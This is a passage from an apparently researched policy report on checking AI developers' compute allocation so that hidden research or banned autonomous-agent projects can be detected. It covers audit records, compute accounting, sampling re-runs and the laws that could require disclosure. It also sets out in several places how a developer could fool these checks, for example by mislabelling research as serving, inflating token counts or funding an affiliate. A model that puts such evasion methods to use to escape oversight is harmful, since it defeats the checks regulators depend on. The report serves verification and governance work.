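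The analogy with nuclear material accounting fails after an alarm, because missing plutonium still exists somewhere and inspectors can look for it. In 2005, operators at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking for months. About 160 kilograms of plutonium had collected in a sealed cell below, and they recovered it. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA often responds to an ambiguous result by having the plant's whole inventory remeasured, which is slow and expensive but can settle the question.

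Using a chip-hour leaves no physical stock for inspectors to measure afterwards. If they count the chips again, they will find the same number whether the chips were used over the past three months to serve customers or to train a forbidden agent. Inspectors can look for logs, bills and saved models, but a developer can delete or alter its own logs, and a trained model's weights can fit on a portable drive.

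Nuclear inspectors also know their measurement errors better. They can test a scale or a chemical analysis against a standard sample and calculate how often it will be wrong by a given amount. The commercial methods can't be tested this way because there is no reference AI company with a known number of serving chips. The closest substitute is DeepSeek's self-reported account of one day.

### How to read a gap

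An alarm doesn't by itself make diversion likely. Suppose that one developer in 20 diverts compute, and that the test flags half of the developers that divert and 5 per cent of the honest ones. Among 1,000 developers, it would flag 25 that divert compute and about 48 that don't, so only about a third of the alarms would be correct. The share would be lower if diversion were rarer. Even with just five developers, all honest, a quarterly test would produce about one false alarm a year.

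The comparison is more useful when the rules limit R&D compute. At present, a developer can hide a project in its declared R&D compute, which can't be checked against commercial figures and at a company like Anthropic could include hundreds of thousands of chips. With a limit, a developer would have to declare any research above the limit as something else, most likely as serving, which can be checked against those figures.

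Suppose a rule limits R&D to 200,000 H100e at a company with OpenAI's fleet. The company still uses 900,000 for R&D, as OpenAI did, and 840,000 to serve customers. To appear compliant, it has to declare 1.54 million for serving, 1.8 times what its customers use. A checker who can estimate serving compute within a factor of 1.5 would raise an alarm about four times in five. With a factor of 2.25, the chance falls to one in three. The comparison could therefore catch a company that ignored the limit and continued a large R&D programme, but it would probably miss one that exceeded the limit by 87,000 H100e.

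Some rules would need less evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that if an agreement only limits how much compute a developer owns, inspectors don't have to know what the chips do. If it only restricts development, they don't have to verify everything customers do with the models, as long as they can establish how the developer divides its compute between development and other purposes. Commercial figures can help establish that division, but they aren't precise enough to do so alone.

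Sudden changes are easier to detect than a constant diversion, because a checker who uses the same method every quarter makes many of the same errors each time. Suppose a developer declares 500,000 H100e for serving and its customers use 490,000, but the checker assumes the chips are twice as fast as they really are and estimates 245,000. If the developer then diverts 100,000 H100e from customers and still declares 500,000 for serving, the checker's estimate falls to 195,000. The estimate and actual customer use both fall by about 20 per cent, so the error in speed doesn't affect the percentage drop.

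A 20 per cent change would still be hard to interpret at a company like Anthropic, whose revenue per dollar of compute fell by 17 per cent in a quarter for apparently ordinary reasons. The same change would be more suspicious at a company with steady sales, stable prices and long contracts. A developer could avoid a sudden change in the figures by increasing the diversion by 1 or 2 per cent each quarter, or by starting before the checker had collected any figures for comparison.

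Inspectors can use even an ambiguous gap to decide where to look. Baker and colleagues list responses that become stricter as the concern grows. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate the part of the company in question, demand more intrusive access than usual and, in an emergency, require the developer to turn off some or all of its chips. They could also impose a partial penalty when the evidence is incomplete, so that a developer can't profit from a series of small violations that each look like an error. It makes sense to begin with questions, because an honest developer can have a large gap. In Anthropic's case, the contracts for the $5 billion of short-term compute would show how much more it cost than the long-term capacity, and so how much of the change came from price.

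Even if declared serving compute exactly matched actual serving compute, customers could still be using it to run agents with little supervision. Sacra reports that 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 depended on how much customers used. A company that uses Claude to check invoices under close supervision may buy the same number of tokens at the same price as one that lets agents work alone for weeks. Both uses count as serving, and the bill doesn't show what the agents were told to do or how often anyone checked on them.

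A developer could run a forbidden project openly by setting up or funding an affiliate that buys tokens at the normal price and uses them to run autonomous agents. The revenue, tokens and chips would all match. The affiliate's size wouldn't necessarily make it stand out, since Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for roughly $8 billion, or about a quarter of its revenue, in those nine months.

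## What inspectors and auditors would have to add

Most of the error in these estimates comes from not knowing numbers that developers already have, such as how many tokens they process, how many of those come from a cache and how fast each chip works. If developers published these numbers, outsiders could estimate serving compute much more accurately. But a developer that was hiding a project could publish false numbers, so inspectors or auditors would also have to check the numbers against the developer's records, and the records against the chips.

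### A table of tokens and chip-hours

Anthropic's stock-market filing leaves out token counts and costs per token, among other things. To fill these gaps, Strauss and O'Reilly propose the kind of reporting that the SEC already requires from oil and gas companies. US producers must report their oil and gas output, the average price they get for each, and the average cost of producing a barrel of oil or the equivalent in gas. They all use the same definitions, so investors can compare them. Strauss and O'Reilly expect Anthropic's filing to set a precedent for other developers that go public.

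They have investors in mind, and a compute checker would need more detail. Cost per token has the same weakness as the serving margin, because a developer that booked forbidden agents' compute as serving would simply report a higher cost. The comparison with oil is also limited. A barrel of oil contains roughly the same energy whoever produces it, but the computing behind a token depends on the token's type and the model's size.

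Inspectors and auditors would need a common definition of a token, because developers split text differently. The same document might be 1,000 tokens at one company and 1,300 at another. Each developer could count its own tokens and also publish its count for a standard set of documents, so that counts could be compared across companies. The definition should include hidden reasoning and exclude the draft tokens that speculative decoding throws away. It should count each token once, even if a second model also reads it to check for misuse.

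For the comparison with declared compute to work, a developer would have to publish at least these figures every month:

| Figure | Breakdown | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | New input, cached input and output, for large, medium and small models | Each type needs a different amount of chip time |
| Recipients of the tokens | API customers, subscribers, free users, built-in features, staff and research | Free and internal use bring in no revenue |
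| Revenue | The same groups of customers, after discounts | It gives the realised price |
| Chip-hours | Serving, internal inference, other R&D and idle time, by type of chip | Chips change jobs during the day |
| Busiest hour | Tokens processed and chips in use | It shows how much capacity is idle at other times |
| Capacity | Contracted, delivered and switched on | Developers sign contracts long before chips arrive |

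The table should list partners' clouds separately. More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that the company doesn't disclose how much it earns through each. Epoch AI points out that a developer may not control the chips that serve such sales, in which case it couldn't move them to research.

With honest figures, the only large uncertainty left would be the speed per chip, which an inspector can measure. Suppose again that a developer declares 500,000 H100e for serving and its customers need 350,000. If it reports its tokens correctly, the speed per chip calculated from the table will be 30 per cent below the true speed. An inspector who timed a few racks on an ordinary day would find them running 43 per cent faster than the calculated speed. If the inspector's measurement were accurate to within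 10 per cent, even a diversion of 45,000 H100e would trigger an alarm half the time.

The developer could avoid this by reporting 43 per cent more tokens than it processed, most easily in its free service, where users receive no bills.

### Three sets of records for the same hours

Dean and Larsen (2026) work with the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and want companies to shift compute away from making models more capable. Their paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describes the records a developer would have to keep. Each job's entry would give its user, chip type, time and chip-hours. For inference, it would also give the model, the number of tokens and whether the developer trains on the results. For research, it would also give the code and data, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started in turn. An auditor could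 then trace a 1,000-chip training job back to an agent that used only 10 chips itself.

The developer would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen give an invented example in which serving uses 19 per cent of compute without a limit on research and 51 per cent with one.

A developer could stay under such a limit by labeling research as serving. To catch this, an auditor could compare three sets of records for the same hours: bills and user accounts, logs from the service customers use, and logs from the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to tasks. The next table shows an invented example for 10,000 chips between 2 and 3 a.m., using DeepSeek's speeds.

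| Record | What it shows | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | All the chips belong to the customer service | 10,000 |
| Serving logs | 43.2 billion new input tokens and 26.6 billion output tokens | 7,000 |
| Bills and user accounts | The part of those tokens that went to customers, paying or free | 5,500 |

The chips were idle or doing other work for 3,000 chip-hours. Another 1,500 went to non-customers, such as staff or research agents. The figures have to match hour by hour because a monthly total could hide the gap, for example if the chips worked unusually fast during the day.

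| Comparison | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bills with serving logs | Invented paying customers; research labelled as customer traffic | Invented free users; an affiliate that pays its bills |
| Serving logs with scheduler | Chips assigned to customers that produced too few tokens | Deliberately slow software |
| Scheduler with electricity meters | Chips that worked without a recorded job | Forbidden work inside a recorded job |

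The comparison with electricity meters is necessary because an auditor has two separate tasks. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes them as checking how the developer uses the compute the auditor can see and making sure there is no more compute elsewhere.

A developer that controls all these records could falsify them consistently, so the auditor should also get records from large API customers and cloud companies, which have their own. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke writes that public companies may have to discuss their token costs in their reports if the costs are large enough to matter to investors. An inspector could also buy the service anonymously, send a few thousand requests and look for them in the developer's logs.

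A financial audit doesn't involve this kind of matching. The auditor checks that customers owed the revenue and that the developer owed the cloud company's bill, and neither depends on whether a chip ran a chatbot or a forbidden agent. The auditor does examine how the developer divides its costs between serving and research, but looks for errors large enough to mislead investors. Renting 87,000 H100e for 90 days costs $376 million. Moving that amount from one category to the other would shift less than 4 per cent of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 and leave its profit unchanged.

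Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure could withstand a determined cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, that is 104,000 H100e for a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, which is still enough for the 87,000-chip project. On their blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any of the details.

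The auditor would also need rules for activities that fit two categories. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors counting doubtful cases as capabilities research, because a developer will describe its work in whatever way avoids the limit. The paper ignores activities that use little compute. That makes sense for a limit on total research, but it would be a serious gap in a ban on autonomous agents, which need few chips.

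### Compute accounting

Scher and Thiergart, as well as Baker and colleagues, describe compute accounting for agreements between rival states. In this method, inspectors measure total compute directly and subtract the declared work they can verify.

They can measure the total in chip-hours or in operations. Electricity meters show which servers are on, but the number of operations is harder to determine:

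operations = power × time × operations per unit of energy

The last factor depends on the type of arithmetic, how much data moves to and from memory, and the cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed of its chips varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. A single power reading may also be consistent with several jobs.

Baker and colleagues show how a developer could hide work by misreporting which server did which job. In their example, one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in an hour, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer declares that the first server did A and the second did B, for a total of 100 units of each. It actually swapped the jobs and completed 200 units of each, so half of the work is undeclared. Inspectors could reject the declaration because an honest developer would have assigned the jobs the other way round.

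Efficiency causes a larger problem. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The declaration can still be honest, because training uses many intermediate results twice, first to calculate the model's output and later to adjust its weights. Storing all of them would take too much memory, so the chips often discard some and recalculate them.

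If the inspectors accept this explanation without checking it, a developer could avoid the repeated calculations and use the other 5 × 10²⁴ operations for something else. With declared training of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance would be proportionally larger, at 10²⁶, which is the threshold in California's SB 53. If the inspectors reject the explanation, honest developers who did repeat the calculations will fail the check.

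Baker and colleagues offer two formulas for how much the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (on-paper operations per hour × utilisation)

hardware operations explained = declared operations × allowance for repeated calculations

For 10²⁵ declared operations on H100s, the first formula gives 2.8 million chip-hours if inspectors assume 50 per cent utilisation and 4.7 million if they assume 30 per cent. The second formula avoids assumptions about utilisation, but it requires estimating operations from power, which is difficult. It suits inference better than training, because inference normally involves no repeated calculations and so needs no allowance for them.

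Inspectors also have to confirm that the declared work took place. The developer keeps the code, data and saved weights for each job, and the inspectors re-run randomly chosen parts in a data centre that both sides trust. If a share *f* of the declared work is false and the inspectors check *n* random samples, then

chance of finding at least one false sample = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of declared work that is false | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
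|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the fleet, which is a big advantage over commercial estimates. But they hold only if a re-run always exposes a false entry. A developer might fake results without doing the computation, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests for this. Inspectors also can't tell from a re-run how long the original job took. If 150,000 of the 500,000 declared H100e support invented requests, nine samples will probably expose them. But if the developer instead overstates the chip time of real requests by 43 per cent, every sample may pass, so inspectors will also have to measure how fast the jobs run.

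Inspectors could try to classify jobs from the outside when they can't re-run them. Training can leave clear signs. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the data centre's power use jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. But Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as inference by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20 per cent. They suggest that inspectors read the code once while the chips run permitted work, record the pattern of power and network use, and investigate if the pattern later changes.

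Another option is to divide the chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text but not the much larger amounts of data that large training runs exchange. This is promising for enforcing a limit on training but much less useful for enforcing a ban on agents, because at DeepSeek's speed one group could generate 237,000 tokens a second, enough for about 80,000 agents like those in Anthropic's biology project.

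### How ready these methods are

The UN (2025), in an advisory brief on verifying frontier AI, includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or in the near future. The technical papers are more cautious, especially about allocation. Scher and Thiergart gave these ratings in November 2024:

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training runs | High | Under 1 year |
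| Patterns of power and network use | High | Under 2 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Secure monitoring hardware beside the chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

The short time for compute accounting is a little misleading, because it depends on re-runs or classification to verify the declared work. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. They consider external sensors suitable mainly where it would be acceptable for a small share of compute to go undeclared.

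Progress since then seems to consist mostly of designs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes devices that copy some of the data passing between chips. The developer commits to its records before learning which ones the inspectors will select, so it can't prepare only those. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* reports that researchers are working on components and pilots. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a related approach, in which chips prove that they are busy with permitted work or that their memory is full. It calls this approach probably practical but says that nobody has demonstrated a robust version. The UK AI Security Institute has tested secure hardware for confidential model evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, but no trial of compute accounting on a working AI fleet appears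 to be public.

Inspectors could start sooner by talking to employees. Large AI projects involve hundreds of them, and Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could begin with little preparation. Inspectors could show employees parts of the declaration and ask whether these match what they know. The developer could have to send many employees to private meetings, so that it wouldn't know who had reported a problem. How well this works depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

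### Who could demand the figures

The SEC has the clearest power to require audited figures, but only for investors' benefit. It has no disclosure rules specific to AI and applies its general rules against omitting or misstating important information, according to Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026). Strauss and O'Reilly think these rules could make Anthropic reveal more about its dealings with cloud companies, but that token reporting would need a new industry standard. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has recommended a first framework for AI disclosures, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, but companies don't have to follow it.

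SEC reporting rules also leave out many private companies. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, proposes reversing 2012 changes that let large private firms avoid public reporting.

State laws apply to private developers too, but they focus on safety procedures. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and reports of serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to have safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar Illinois law that adds annual independent audits from 2028. As these articles describe them, none of the three laws requires a developer to report how it divides its compute.

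| Who could ask | What they can obtain | Whether it covers compute use |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Accounts and other information important to investors | Spending only, unless the SEC asks for more |
| California and New York | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Only if a developer includes compute in its framework |
| Illinois | Similar documents, with independent audits from 2028 | The same, though an auditor might then check the figures |
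| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Internal systems and data | Yes, with Anthropic's consent |

Dean and Larsen suggest that developers disclose compute first in their SB 53 frameworks, because false reports there could bring penalties, and later in their financial reports. The penalties may be too small to deter a serious violation. New York's maximum fine for a first offence is $1 million, less than 0.3 per cent of the cost of renting 87,000 H100e for 90 days.

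The evaluators are the only people on the list who would examine compute use directly. Anthropic plans to bring them in from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have. They would monitor how compute is divided, verify safety practices and report incidents. No law requires Anthropic to start or continue this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept evaluators unilaterally but will take other steps to slow development only if the whole industry does. A government that relied on evaluators to enforce a ban would therefore need a law that gave them access to every developer and protected their right to report what they found.

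### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Developers have good reason to keep some of these figures secret, because a competitor that knew how many tokens a model processed and how many chip-hours that took could estimate the model's size and the quality of the software that runs it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's assessment. Scher and Thiergart warn that in an international race, governments might guard model weights and code as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons.

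A developer could publish broad totals and give the details only to inspectors. For the most sensitive checks, the trusted data centre could report only whether the declaration was correct. Developers can change their minds about what must stay secret. In December 2026 Anthropic released its pretraining loss curve, which shows how well successive models predict text before later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that developers rarely share such data, and that OpenAI had published its own curve a month earlier. In 2025 DeepSeek published its tokens, chips and speeds, though no law required it.

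Serving logs can also contain users' private conversations. Most of the matching needs only token counts, times and account numbers, and the developer could replace the account numbers with codes. Re-running a customer's request does require the text, but inspectors could avoid this by re-running only requests they sent themselves. Dean and Larsen's records omit the text for customers whose contracts forbid the developer from keeping it. This protects those customers, but an affiliate could use such a contract to hide what it tells its agents to do.

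The cost depends on how precise the inspectors need to be. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might have to install a sensor for every chip to keep errors small, which would mean millions of devices. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have filled about 9,700 racks if it had consisted entirely of GB200s. Replacing insecure chips would cost far more. At $30,000 each, 4 million new H100s would come to $120 billion. Comparing records requires no sensors or new chips, and developers already keep bills and scheduler records to run their businesses. The main expense would be staff who understand the systems well enough to notice false entries.
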